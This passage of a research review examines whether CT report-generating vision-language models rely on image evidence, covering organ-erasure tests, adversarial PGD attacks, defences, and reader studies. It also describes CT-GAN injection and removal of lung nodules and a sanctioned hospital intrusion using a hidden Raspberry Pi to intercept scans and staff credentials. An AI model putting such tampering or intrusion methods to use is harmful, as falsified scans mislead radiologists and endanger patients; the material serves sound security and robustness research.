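In another test, which needs no editing of the scans, Liu and colleagues paired patients who differed in one finding but had the same labels for all the others. They then checked how often the model gave the higher score to the patient with the finding. Inferring atelectasis from an effusion doesn't help a model on this test, because either both patients have the effusion or neither does. CT-CHAT's AUROC fell by 0.09 and NV-Reason-CT's by 0.05. Some of their apparent accuracy therefore probably comes from findings that occur together, although matching also changes which patients the test includes.

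Erasing an organ is a crude substitute for removing a lesion. Liu and colleagues took scans with lesions outlined by experts and replaced each lesion with normal tissue of the same organ. As a control, they made an equal edit to a healthy part of that organ. They report results for encoders, scored by how often removing the lesion lowered the match between the scan and a sentence about the lesion by more than the control edit did. An encoder that ignored the lesion would score about 50%. ORGANIC-3D scored highest but still failed for more than a quarter of the lesions. On chest lesions, CT-CLIP scored 55.9%, Merlin 58.5%, COLIPRI 70.1% and ORGANIC-3D 74.9%. On tumours of the liver, pancreas and kidneys, the scores in the same order were 46.9%, 60.2%, 64.3% and 70.7%.

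The left-right test keeps the scan the same and swaps "left" and "right" in the sentence. A scan with a left effusion should match "Effusion in the left pleural space" better than the same sentence with "right". Guessing gives 50%. On CT-RATE, COLIPRI scored 51.0%, CT-CLIP 55.2%, the best public encoder 65.7% and ORGANIC-3D 76.9%. COLIPRI's result is surprising because it is among the most accurate public encoders and supplied the starting weights for NV-Reason-CT. However, the test measures how COLIPRI matches a whole scan to a sentence. NV-Reason-CT's language model receives every token with its coordinates, so it may be able to distinguish left from right when COLIPRI can't.

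Models that generate text also have trouble with location. *Lost in Volume* (Monon, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to turn 1,601 CT-RATE reports into 9,077 questions about side, height, depth and neighbouring structures. Eight 3D medical VLMs answered 34% correctly on average, and CT-CHAT did best with 43.7%. The scans were unedited, so a model could still answer correctly by guessing from where a disease usually occurs. This matters for attack studies because a model may put a nodule in the wrong lung without any attack, an error that the 18 CT-RATE labels don't record.

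### Training a model to react to missing evidence

ORGANIC-3D's encoder starts from COLIPRI's weights and grid of 13,824 tokens. It adds 144 learned vectors called anatomy queries, eight for each of 16 organ groups and 16 for the whole scan. Each query collects information from the grid into one token. A sentence about the left kidney is then compared only with the left kidney's tokens. The encoder needs organ masks only during training.

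During training, the encoder also receives edited scans. If $\ell_f$ is its score for a finding $f$, $V^{\text{t}}$ the scan without the affected organ and $V^{\text{c}}$ the scan without a control organ, the organ erasure loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ev}} = \rho\big(\ell_f(V^{\text{t}}) - b_f\big) + \rho\big(\ell_f(V^{\text{c}}) - \ell_f(V)\big).$$

The function $\rho$ penalises differences in either direction, but penalises extreme ones less than squaring would. Training therefore pushes the score towards a base rate $b_f$ when the organ is missing, and keeps it at its original value when only the control organ is missing. The base rate starts as the finding's frequency in the training data. That frequency is a sensible target because a doctor who can't see the kidneys knows only how common kidney masses are.

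Three more losses each add a requirement. First, when the software mirrors a scan from left to right, the sentence with the sides swapped must match the mirrored scan better than the original sentence does. Second, a patient with a finding must score higher than the matched patient without it. Third, each organ's queries must draw most of their information from inside that organ.

A similar rule trains the language model, Qwen3.5-4B. Let $d(V')$ be the logarithm of how many times more likely the correct answer is on the patient's own scan than on another scan $V'$. The loss is

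$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dep}} = \sum_{V'} \max\big(0,\, 1 - d(V')\big) + 0.5\,\big|d(V^{\text{c}})\big|,$$

where $V'$ is either the matched patient's scan or the patient's own scan without the affected organ. The sum reaches zero only when the correct answer is at least $e$, or about 2.7, times as likely on the real scan as on each of the others. The last term penalises any change in the answer after a control erasure, so the model can't do well by answering "No" to everything that looks edited.

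Liu and colleagues added these parts one at a time. For the encoder, the queries and organ matching raised left-right accuracy on CT-RATE from 52.7% to 74.9%, but the extra AUROC lost when organs were erased, compared with the control, rose only from 12.1 to 13.5 points. The special losses raised it to 28.5 points without reducing accuracy. The plainly fine-tuned VLM in the table used this encoder but withdrew only 30.7% of its chest findings. An encoder that reacts to missing organs is therefore not enough if the language model can get its training reward by guessing.

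### Accuracy of the written reports

The results for the free-text reports are less dramatic. The table gives label-based F1 for these reports. It also gives image-attributable F1, which is a report's F1 for the right patient minus the same report's F1 for another patient. Liu and colleagues calculated this second measure on simple reports assembled from the yes/no answers.

| Model | F1, free text, CT-RATE | F1, free text, Merlin | Image-attributable F1, CT-RATE | Image-attributable F1, Merlin |
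|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT-CHAT | 17.3 | 1.1 | 13.0 | 0.9 |
| OmniCT | 38.4 | 4.2 | 28.8 | 9.2 |
| NV-Reason-CT | 56.5 | 26.2 | 37.3 | 20.2 |
| ORGANIC-3D | 56.8 | 37.7 | 37.6 | 37.4 |

On chest scans, NV-Reason-CT and ORGANIC-3D score almost the same on both measures, although the shares of findings they withdraw after organ erasure differ by 29 points. ORGANIC-3D's advantage on CT-RATE therefore reflects which parts of the scan it uses, or how it handles erased organs, more than how much patient information it extracts. ORGANIC-3D clearly leads on abdominal scans, but unlike NV-Reason-CT, it was also trained on Merlin.

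The ablations on written reports give reason not to treat the 96.8% as a result about reports. Adding the dependence loss slightly raised the AUROC of the yes/no answers but lowered free-text F1 on CT-RATE from 27.4 to 19.8. F1 rose to 56.8 only when Liu and colleagues trained the model to begin each report with a list of the abnormal findings it had claimed. A finding that the model withdraws would drop out of this list, and probably out of the text that follows. However, Liu and colleagues don't report how often the text itself changes after an erasure, and the reports from the other generators don't necessarily match their answers.

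### Recognising the edit instead of the missing finding

A model trained on scans with erased organs might learn to detect a patch with no vessels or texture, identify the organ from the patch's position, and omit that organ's findings, without learning what a tumour looks like. Erasing a control organ instead doesn't rule this out, because the patch is then in a different place and the model would still report the first organ's findings.

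Liu and colleagues also tested two fills that they had not used in training, water and the organ's own median density. Both the encoder and the VLM still responded to them far more strongly than did NV-Reason-CT or models trained without the special losses. The model therefore did not simply memorise the values for fat and soft tissue. But an organ filled with a single density is easy to recognise whatever that density is.

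The tests with smaller edits or no edits are more informative, and the gains on them were modest. The ORGANIC-3D encoder scored 74.9% on removed chest lesions, compared with 68.4% for COLIPRI fine-tuned on the same data. On removed tumours, the scores were 70.7% and 70.1%. On matched chest patients, the AUROCs were 0.825 and 0.812. The largest gain by far was on the type of edit ORGANIC-3D had trained on. A model should withdraw a finding when its organ is missing, but doing so doesn't establish that "nodule" depends on the nodule when the lung is intact.

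Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, investigated the same objection more fully on single images. They used 219 images with lesions from colonoscopy, X-ray, ultrasound, MRI and CT. An inpainting model filled each lesion with plausible surroundings, and for the control it filled a region of the same shape elsewhere in the image. Their score, the evidence sensitivity gap, is

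$$\text{ESG} = \Pr(\text{denied} \mid \text{lesion erased}) - \Pr(\text{denied} \mid \text{control edit}).$$

A model denies a finding if it answers that the finding is absent or refers the case to a person. A model scores zero if it always gives the same answer or if it denies every finding in an edited image.

Nine commercial VLMs answered correctly on 83% to 89% of images that still had the lesion, but also reported the finding on 41% to 62% of images where it had been erased. ESG ranged from 0.27 to 0.47. None reported a finding when the researchers replaced the image with plain grey, so the question alone did not cause the errors. However, specialists still saw the finding in 16 of 36 erased images. On the 20 they accepted as clear, the commercial models reported it 43% of the time, which is strong evidence of a real failure despite the small sample.

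Gurram and colleagues then trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on such edits. It reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions, with an ESG of 0.758. Several checks suggest that it learned more than the traces of editing. With editing tools it had not trained on, its ESG fell to 0.66 and 0.64 but remained above that of three commercial models. An early version denied 86.7% of the lesions after full erasure, but only 19.6% when they erased half of the lesion. When they pasted the lesion back into the edited image, it denied only 7.0%, whereas a model that only recognised editing should have denied these lesions too.

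The improvement did not carry over to unedited images. On 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, one with a polyp and one without from the same video, MedScope-4B's gap was 0.243, the same as before the special training. Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.466. In another test, MedScope-4B answered "absent" for all 100 chest X-rays with a collapsed lung. A later version that also trained on unedited images scored 0.534 on the colonoscopy pairs. These are single images and mostly not CT, but they show that a model can pass careful checks on edited images without getting better at unedited ones. ORGANIC-3D's training included unedited scans from matched patients, which should help. Its modest gain on matched patients is a better guide to ordinary use than its 96.8% result.

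### Taking the image away from the language model

Researchers can also leave the scan unchanged and remove or replace the visual input that the language model receives from it. Bumgardner, Klusty and colleagues (2026) did this in *Curriculum-Driven 3D CT Report Generation* with a chest CT report generator that compresses each scan into 32 visual tokens, from the top of the chest to the bottom. On 304 scans, clinical F1 was 0.222 with the normal tokens, 0.096 with all tokens set to zero, 0.121 with random tokens and 0.122 with another patient's tokens.

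Bumgardner and colleagues conclude from the zeroed result that 56.6% of the generation quality comes from the patient's own visual content. The other patient's tokens are a fairer baseline, because the model never received zeros in training and they may lower its score for that reason alone. Against that baseline, the share is 45%. It is 37% for the final version of the model, which they trained further on full radiology reports (F1 of 0.190 with the patient's own tokens and 0.119 with the other patient's). The rest of the F1 comes from naming common abnormalities.

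The normal score in this experiment is also only about half of the 0.422 that the same training stage reached on all 2,984 test scans, and chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Comparing the four conditions should still be meaningful if they shared the same settings, but the percentages may not apply to the model at its best.

In an earlier version of the model, a bug made the software skip part of the model's connection to the image while it was writing reports. Fixing the bug raised F1 from 0.122 to 0.304. Word-by-word probabilities would hardly have revealed it, because most words in a report follow from the words before them. When Bumgardner and colleagues gave the finished model the correct preceding words and zeroed the visual tokens, its average loss rose by only 1%. The increase was about twice as large on words for abnormalities as on generic text.

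A generator can also get its findings from text. In *Enhancing Fine-Grained Spatial Grounding in 3D CT Report Generation via Discriminative Guidance*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) put a classifier's results for the 18 CT-RATE abnormalities into the prompt as written cues. They then trained a second generator with the cues but no visual tokens. It scored about the same as the full model on standard measures, with a CRG of 0.560 against the full model's 0.555. The full model was consistently better only at identifying which lobe of the lung a finding was in.

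In the cue-only system, only the classifier processes the scan. Giving the language model the image as well added almost nothing to the scores that most papers report. A system can therefore get a high F1 even if its language model can't detect when the cues contradict the scan.

Wang and colleagues also found that training with correct cues teaches the generator to copy them. When they removed the cues at test time, F1 fell from 0.606 to 0.094. Randomly deleting 30% of the cue entries during training raised F1 without cues to 0.366, still below the 0.440 of a generator that had never used cues. F1 with cues stayed at 0.603. Even with the random deletions, F1 was 0.916 with correct cues and 0.603 with the classifier's imperfect ones, so the visual tokens seem to correct few of the cues' mistakes. Wang and colleagues did not test deliberately false cues, which would measure this directly.

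### Slices reordered and slices removed

*Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of change on the same patients, using MRI instead of CT. Each of the 90 patients had a brain tumour that a laboratory had identified as either a glioblastoma, which starts in the brain, or a metastasis from a cancer elsewhere. Four VLMs received the slices as separate images and had to name the tumour type or answer "unsure", once with T1 images taken after a contrast injection and once with T2 images, which highlight fluid and swelling.

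In some runs, Khoramfar and colleagues reversed or shuffled the slices. In others, they removed every slice that showed the tumour or the swelling around it, so the right answer should be "unsure". A neuroradiologist reviewed 30 of these reduced scans and answered "unsure" for all of them.

| Model and images | Answer changed, slices reversed | Answer changed, slices shuffled | Tumour type named without tumour slices |
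|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, T1 | 5.6% | 11.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.4, T2 | 14.4% | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, T1 | 11.1% | 3.3% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, T2 | 21.1% | 16.7% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, T1 | 7.8% | 11.1% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, T2 | 16.7% | 27.8% | 1.1% |
| MedGemma-27B, T1 | 23.9% | 19.3% | 76.1% |
| MedGemma-27B, T2 | 48.9% | 57.8% | 27.8% |

Every model was more stable under reversal on T1 images than on T2, but also named a tumour type more often on T1 after the tumour was removed. The T1 results would therefore look better than the T2 results on a test of stability alone, but worse on a test of whether the models respond to the tumour's removal. One likely reason is that the models gave definite answers more readily on T1, where they were also more accurate. Instructions also matter, but GPT-5.4 still named a type for 20.0% of the reduced T1 scans when the prompt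 explicitly told it to answer "unsure" if the evidence was insufficient.

The removal test carries over to CT report generators more easily than the reordering test. These VLMs read a sequence of pictures, so the order is partly a matter of presentation. A 3D encoder treats neighbouring slices as adjacent tissue, so shuffling them would destroy the shapes of the organs. Reversing them would mirror the volume and point the heart to the wrong side, so a changed report could be correct. Preprocessing software also usually restores the proper orientation from the file header. Removing slices resembles a problem that occurs in hospitals, where an incomplete transfer can cut off part of a scan. A CT report generator that still described the missing part as normal would make the same mistake as these VLMs.

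### Why robustness needs both tests

Research on adversarial examples distinguishes excessive sensitivity, where a model's answer changes although the correct answer has not, from excessive invariance, where the model's answer stays the same although the correct answer has changed. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found both errors in the same networks. PGD attacks test only for excessive sensitivity. A model that writes the same normal report for every scan is the extreme case of invariance.

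Making a model less sensitive to irrelevant changes can cause it to miss relevant ones. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that classifiers trained to resist small perturbations were more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that altered the true answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made small changes to images that led people to assign them to a different class. Some models were provably robust to these changes, so they kept their original answers, which were now wrong.

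On CT without contrast, a healthy liver measures roughly 50 to 65 HU, and radiologists often take a value below 40 HU as a sign of fatty liver. With a budget of 4/255, an attack on NV-Reason-CT can change each voxel by up to 16 HU, enough to lower a whole liver from 55 to 39 HU. A generator trained to keep its report the same under every change within that budget might therefore miss fatty liver in real patients. The same budget causes no such conflict for a solid lung nodule, which differs from its surroundings by hundreds of HU. The safe budget therefore depends on the finding, and a single value for the whole scan may be too large for some diseases.

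Organ erasure with a control already tests both requirements in a mild form, since the model has to react to one edit and ignore another. But it is a weak test of stability because nobody optimises the control edit to cause an error. A stricter version could use the chest lesions that experts have outlined in CT-RATE scans. For every lesion that a generator reports correctly, researchers would have it write one new report after they replace the lesion with normal tissue, and another after they attack the scan with PGD but leave the lesion in place. The finding should disappear from the first report and remain in the second. If it remains in both, the generator may have resisted the attack only because it wasn't using the lesion.

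## Tampered scans shown to radiologists

A radiologist is supposed to check a generated report against the scan before signing it. This check can catch errors caused by a small adversarial perturbation, because the true anatomy is still visible. But if the attacker adds or removes a lesion, the radiologist sees the same false image that the report generator was given, so a draft that matches it will look correct.

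### How CT-GAN adds and removes nodules

Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) ran the experiment that began research on this kind of tampering, described in *CT-GAN*. They used a public collection of 888 chest CTs to train one generative adversarial network (GAN) to add large lung nodules and another to remove them. In a GAN, one network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other.

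For both GANs, the software cuts a cube of 32 × 32 × 32 voxels out of the scan and blanks the central 16 × 16 × 16. The GAN then fills the gap based on the surrounding tissue. The researchers trained the first GAN only on nodules 10 to 16 mm wide, so it adds a large nodule. They trained the second on spots less than 3 mm wide, so it fills the gap with nearly normal lung. The collection had only 169 nodules of the right size for the first GAN, so the researchers flipped, shifted and rotated them to make 11,323 training examples.

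Rescaling leaves the new tissue too smooth. The software therefore measures the noise in the original tissue, adds the same amount to the new cube, blends the cube into its surroundings and pastes it back. To remove cancer, it repeats these steps until it finds no nodule wider than 3 mm. To add cancer, it inserts up to four nodules. The process takes milliseconds and needs no human help, so malware could run it between the scan and the diagnosis. Unlike PGD, it needs no access to the model that will read the scan.

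### The blind trial

Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience read 80 scans, spending about ten minutes on each scan. They looked for nodules wider than 3 mm and did not know anyone had altered the scans. A lung cancer screening model that had won a million-dollar competition in 2017 analyzed the same scans. In the table, a reading is wrong if it did not match the patient's true condition.

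| Scans in the blind trial | Number of scans | Wrong readings, radiologists | Wrong readings, screening model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, no cancer | 10 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Unaltered, cancer | 10 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Cancer added | 30 | 89 of 90 | 30 of 30 |
| Cancer removed | 30 | 81 of 90 | 26 of 30 |

The radiologists made only one error in 60 readings of unaltered scans, so carelessness can't explain their errors on the altered ones. They judged that a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy, and that all of them needed follow-up. When asked afterwards whether anything had looked abnormal, only one radiologist mentioned anything, and that was noise where a cancer had been removed from a scan.

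Mirsky and colleagues give average success rates of 99.2% for adding cancer and 95.8% for removing it. Their per-patient counts support the first figure but give a 90% success rate for removal among the radiologists. They also write that the tampering completely fooled the screening model, but the model still flagged cancer in four of the 30 patients whose nodules CT-GAN had removed.

### What changed when the radiologists knew

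In the open trial, Mirsky and colleagues told the same radiologists about the attack and asked them to find the fake, real and removed nodules in 20 more scans. The warning helped with added cancers, though the radiologists were still right only 61% of the time. It hardly helped with removals. The radiologists recognised 2 of 30 removals and wrongly suspected a removal in 5 of 23 unaltered places. The paper gives conflicting success rates for the attack after the warning, 60% and 70% for adding cancer and 87% and 90% for removing it.

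The difference makes sense because a suspicious reader can inspect an added nodule for odd edges or texture. A removed nodule leaves ordinary-looking lung, so the reader would have to notice one slightly wrong patch in the whole scan.

Cruder tampering is much easier to spot. Mirsky and colleagues also pasted real nodules from other patients into ten scans and mixed these with ten authentic ones. One of the radiologists identified all ten fakes, which had cut-off airways and mismatched noise, but also called three authentic scans fake.

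The CT-GAN trials tested only one disease, with only three radiologists, all in the first decade of their careers. Mirsky and colleagues argue that more readers would probably not have changed the result, because these three agreed closely. But agreement among three people is weak evidence of how much other radiologists would differ.

The trials also don't appear to have included earlier scans of the same patients. A radiologist who remembers last year's CT, or can open it, may question why a 14 mm nodule is missing from the new scan. An attacker with access to the archive could alter the old scan too, but that would add more chances of a mistake.

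Mirsky and colleagues published their code and altered scans, so researchers could run today's report generators on the scans the radiologists read. They would also need the original scans, to exclude nodules that a generator missed even before the attack removed them.

### Reaching the scans in a hospital

Mirsky and colleagues broke into a hospital's radiology department, with the hospital's permission, to test whether an outsider could access the scans. They waited one night until the cleaning staff opened the doors. In 30 seconds, they connected a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card, between the CT scanner's workstation and the network that leads to the image archive. They hid the device under a floor panel and could control it over Wi-Fi from the waiting room, about 20 metres away.

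They then scanned a medical dummy, and the device intercepted the images. The hospital's system sent the scan over the network twice, once without encryption and once over a connection that was meant to be encrypted but left the images readable. Within ten minutes, the device also captured the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members.

The problem extended beyond one hospital. The supplier of the archive software, which had more than 2,000 installations, told the researchers that its customers did not encrypt this traffic because doing so was "not common practice". A search found 1,849 medical image servers and 842 archive servers exposed to the internet. These figures are more than seven years old, and many hospitals may have improved their security since. Digital signatures on scans would reveal tampering if the viewing software checked them.

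Someone who can intercept scans in this way could add an adversarial perturbation instead of a fake nodule. That seems a worse choice for most attackers, since it requires access to the report generator or a good substitute, and a careful radiologist can correct the report. Its main advantage may be that it is easier to deny. If a doctor later reopens the scan, it still shows the true anatomy, and the wrong report looks like an ordinary AI mistake.

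### Newer synthetic lesions

Most of the later reader studies come from researchers who make synthetic lesions to train other models. Like an attacker, they want to know whether the lesions look real.

Kannan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Lung Nodule Synthesis via Histogram-Regularized Latent Diffusion Models*, insert nodules of a chosen type, shape and density into a full CT volume. They use a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in many small steps. One radiologist judged 50 real and 50 synthetic nodules and was right 66% of the time with tightly cropped images, but only 56% of the time with the whole lung volume, which is not clearly better than guessing. The researchers conclude that the nodules sit in believable places, so seeing the surroundings doesn't help a reader identify the synthetic ones. They may be right, but with 100 nodules and one reader,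 the drop from 66% to 56% could also be chance.

A larger test gave a similar result. In *FreeTumor*, Wu, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) showed 13 radiologists from four hospitals 90 CT volumes, half with a real lesion and half with a synthetic one. The lesions were COVID-19 damage and tumours of the liver, pancreas, kidney and lung. The radiologists recognised 51.1% of the synthetic lesions as fake. Their overall accuracy was 60.8%, so they also called about 30% of the real lesions fake. They did worst on the pancreas, where they recognised only 30.8% of the synthetic tumours.

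More experienced radiologists did better in this test. The six juniors recognised 41.5% of the synthetic lesions, which implies about 59% for the other seven. Individual readers can differ even more. In *Towards Generalizable Tumor Synthesis* (2024), four radiologists each judged 240 CT volumes for each of three organs, and two of them mistook more than 60% of the synthetic tumours for real ones. This variation is a good reason to doubt that three readers were enough to test CT-GAN.

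Cronshaw and Williams (2026) tested far more readers on an easier task. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports that they showed 182 radiologists 30 single images, 20 of them entirely AI-generated. The radiologists recognised 75% of the fakes overall and 70% of the fake CT images, and experience made no difference. Only 24% recognised the most convincing fake, a head CT. These results probably overstate how well radiologists would detect tampering, because an image generated from scratch can contain errors anywhere, while a scan with one false nodule is otherwise genuine.

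All these readers knew that some of the lesions or images were fake, and Wu and colleagues even told their readers where each lesion was. Radiologists at work get no such warning. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) describes how Tordjman and colleagues (2026) used X-rays to measure the difference a warning makes. Seventeen radiologists reviewed 264 images, half of them synthetic. Before they learned the purpose of the study, 41% noticed that images made with ChatGPT were AI-generated. Once they knew, they told real images from fake ones with 75% accuracy.

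None of these newer CT experiments tested removing lesions, so the evidence on removal, which is the greater danger for a patient, still comes mainly from CT-GAN.

### Errors in the draft when the scan is intact

After an adversarial perturbation, the radiologist still sees an accurate scan, but the model's draft report is wrong. Whether the radiologist notices the error depends on how carefully they compare the report with the scan.

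Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, tested how simulated AI drafts affect chest CT reporting. They had GPT-4 write a draft for each of 20 CT-RATE scans from its original report and put one to three errors, such as missed or invented findings, into half of the drafts. One qualified radiologist and two trainees each read all 20 scans, half with a draft and half with the usual template of normal statements. Another radiologist then counted the clinically significant errors in the signed reports.

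Reports that began as AI drafts averaged 0.27 significant errors, compared with 0.38 for templates, but the difference was not statistically significant. Median reporting time fell from 573 seconds with templates to 435 seconds with AI drafts. Acosta and colleagues suggest that drafts can save time without making reports less accurate, even when some drafts contain errors.

The result is encouraging but doesn't show much about how many planted errors the readers caught. The averages correspond to 8 errors in 30 reports and 11 in 29. About 15 of the 30 drafts contained planted errors, so there were between 15 and 45 planted errors in total. The eight remaining errors could all be the readers' own, or the readers could have missed as many as half of the planted ones. Four of the researchers also work for a company that develops radiology AI.

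The design probably made fabrications easier to catch than omissions, because the software highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft. This would draw attention to an invented nodule but could not mark an omitted one. The comparison with the template is also less reassuring than it seems. A normal template omits every abnormality, as a completely successful omission attack would, but radiologists know that the template contains no information about the patient, so they have more reason to trust a draft that seems to describe the scan.

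### How wrong advice affects what readers see

Experiments on mammograms show misplaced trust more clearly, and their results are more worrying. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers.

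A later experiment, described in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), examined missed cancers and false alarms separately. Its 60 mammograms included 14 cases in which the AI missed a cancer and 14 in which it raised a false alarm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median reader found 39% of the cancers when the AI missed them, compared with 71% without AI. Eye tracking showed that readers given the wrong AI result were less likely to look at the cancer and looked at it for less time. This directly supports the concern that an omission gives the reader no reason to look.

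If the same rates applied to CT, radiologists would find only 39 of every 100 cancers that an attack had removed from the draft report, compared with 71 if they had no draft.

AI errors could mislead radiologists more or less often on CT than in the mammogram experiments. Radiologists may examine the scan before they open the draft, which should protect them. But a chest CT has hundreds of slices and its report makes dozens of statements, while a mammogram suggestion is a single category. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reviews research that found people rely more on automated advice when it is harder to verify. The AI was also wrong unusually often in both mammogram experiments. A generator that is nearly always right would give radiologists less practice in catching its errors and more reason to trust it.

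Radiologists can miss even a large, plainly visible object when they are looking for something else. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched chest CTs for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists missed it. Radiologists may therefore fail to correct a generated report even when the perturbation leaves the anatomy readable.

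Time pressure will affect how often radiologists take that chance. In a reader assessment of NV-Reason-CT by Myronenko and colleagues, the average time radiologists reported for reading a scan and preparing a report fell from 26.25 to 13.13 minutes with the AI's draft. The radiologists said that they had reviewed each case carefully first and had not missed any findings. If so, they saved time on writing and still checked the images properly. A busy radiologist might instead save time by looking at the images less. The assessment recorded opinions and self-reported times, and Myronenko and colleagues say that accuracy and safety need separate evaluation.

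### Clinical use and real incidents

Radiologists already use AI drafts in patient care for plain X-rays. One US academic health system used them from November 2023 to April 2024. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists edited AI-generated chest X-ray reports, and a senior radiologist reviewed and finalised every report. The juniors' reports scored 4.36 for quality with AI help and 4.12 without it. Two radiologists could catch a false draft under this arrangement, though the senior radiologist may trust a report that a colleague has already checked.

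The CT reader studies by Acosta and colleagues and by Myronenko and colleagues took place outside routine care, so they do not show whether any hospital relies on a CT report generator or whether any regulator has cleared one.

The tampering experiments are not evidence of real attacks either. Mirsky and colleagues had the hospital's permission and intercepted a scan of a dummy, and their radiologists read research scans. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* notes that the X-ray experiment by Tordjman and colleagues documents no change in any patient's care. A real case could be hard to recognise because, unless the hospital had kept an untouched copy of the scan for comparison, a lung with a nodule digitally removed would look healthy.

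## Defences tested in medical imaging

No published study appears to have tested a defence on a model that writes reports from 3D CT scans. Researchers have tested defences on related models, most of which classify single images or answer questions about them. The only test on full CT volumes used segmentation models.

No single defence protects against every kind of attack. For example, training a model to resist small perturbations doesn't protect it from a false sentence in the prompt, and checking that a file is unaltered doesn't help if someone changed the scan before the first check. The choice of defence therefore depends on which attack a hospital expects.

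### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, researchers attack a model while it is still learning. For each batch of training examples, they run PGD to find perturbations that make the model fail, then update the model's parameters so that it gives the right output anyway. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the training examples, the goal is

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,q,y)}\left[\, \max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L_{\theta}(x+\delta,\, q,\, y) \right].$$

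The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with a perturbation $\delta$ within the budget. The outer minimum is taken over the model's parameters, which training adjusts to keep that loss low. PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so the model learns to resist the perturbations that PGD finds, but others that raise the loss more may exist.

In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Qwen3-VL-4B, a small general-purpose VLM. They trained and tested it on 88,995 pairs, each with one image and one multiple-choice question, covering eight types of medical image. Of these pairs, 15,808 used CT, but every image was 2D, so the model never processed a CT volume.

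In the first training stage, the model learned to reproduce reference answers under PGD attacks designed to raise its error. In the second, reinforcement learning trained it to write better reasoning before answering, under PGD attacks designed to lower its reward. Pramana and colleagues also trained versions without attacks, and versions that answered directly and skipped the second stage.

| Version of Qwen3-VL-4B | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy under PGD |
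|---|---|---|
| Original model, no medical training | 78.00% | 59.50% |
| Ordinary training, direct answers | 95.43% | 26.07% |
| Ordinary training, written reasoning | 94.25% | 25.14% |
| Adversarial training, direct answers | 92.77% | 82.27% |
| Adversarial training, written reasoning | 91.47% | 84.45% |

Under attack, the adversarially trained model scored 25 points higher than the original model. The gain over ordinary training was larger, at 59 points, because ordinary training had made the model far more fragile. Adversarial training also raised the reasoning version's error rate on clean images by about half, from 5.75% to 8.53%.

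It's hard to judge how severe the attack was, because Pramana and colleagues don't state the perturbation budget they used for testing. An accuracy of 25% is also about what guessing would score on four-option questions, and a strong white-box attack should be able to push accuracy well below that, because it steers the model away from the correct answer. The training budget is unclear too. In the method description, PGD changes the image, but the listed settings give a budget of 0.01 on "input embeddings", the vectors that represent the input inside the model. A budget on those vectors can't be converted into grey levels or HU.

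The reasoning version had a two-point lead, but it also went through a second round of adversarial training. The lead could equally come from that extra training or, as Pramana and colleagues suggest, from written reasoning helping the model recover from misleading visual cues.

Adversarial training for a report generator would need a different attack. PGD on a whole report can succeed just by changing routine phrasing, and training would then teach the model to keep its phrasing stable while its findings stayed vulnerable. Targeting the words that state whether each abnormality is present would make more sense.

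### Training only the image encoder

Adversarial training can also retrain only the image encoder and leave the language model unchanged. Banerjee and Saifuddin (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs*, compared three defences that do this on LLaVA-1.5, an older general-purpose VLM. TeCoA trains the encoder to match perturbed images with the right text. FARE trains it to represent a perturbed image in nearly the same way as the original encoder represented the clean one. SLADE does something similar for the whole image and for small patches of it.

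If $f_0$ is the original encoder and $f_{\phi}$ the one in training, FARE's objective is essentially

$$\min_{\phi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\, \max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} \lVert f_{\phi}(x+\delta) - f_0(x) \rVert^2 \right].$$

This defence would suit CT well because it needs only scans, not reports or labels, and the rest of the generator could stay unchanged. Several CT report generators share encoders, so one robust encoder might protect more than one of them.

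Banerjee and Saifuddin attacked the visual tokens with ten steps of PGD. One version of the attack changed each pixel by at most 4/255. The other limited only the overall size of the perturbation (its L2 norm, the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes), so it could change some pixels more than others. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays and includes MedGemma, an undefended medical model, for comparison.

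| Model | Clean X-rays | Limit on each pixel | Limit on overall size |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, no defence | 38.9% | 33.3% | 28.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 with SLADE | 38.5% | 34.9% | 29.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 with TeCoA | 38.5% | 37.6% | 35.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 with FARE | 36.5% | 34.1% | 26.9% |
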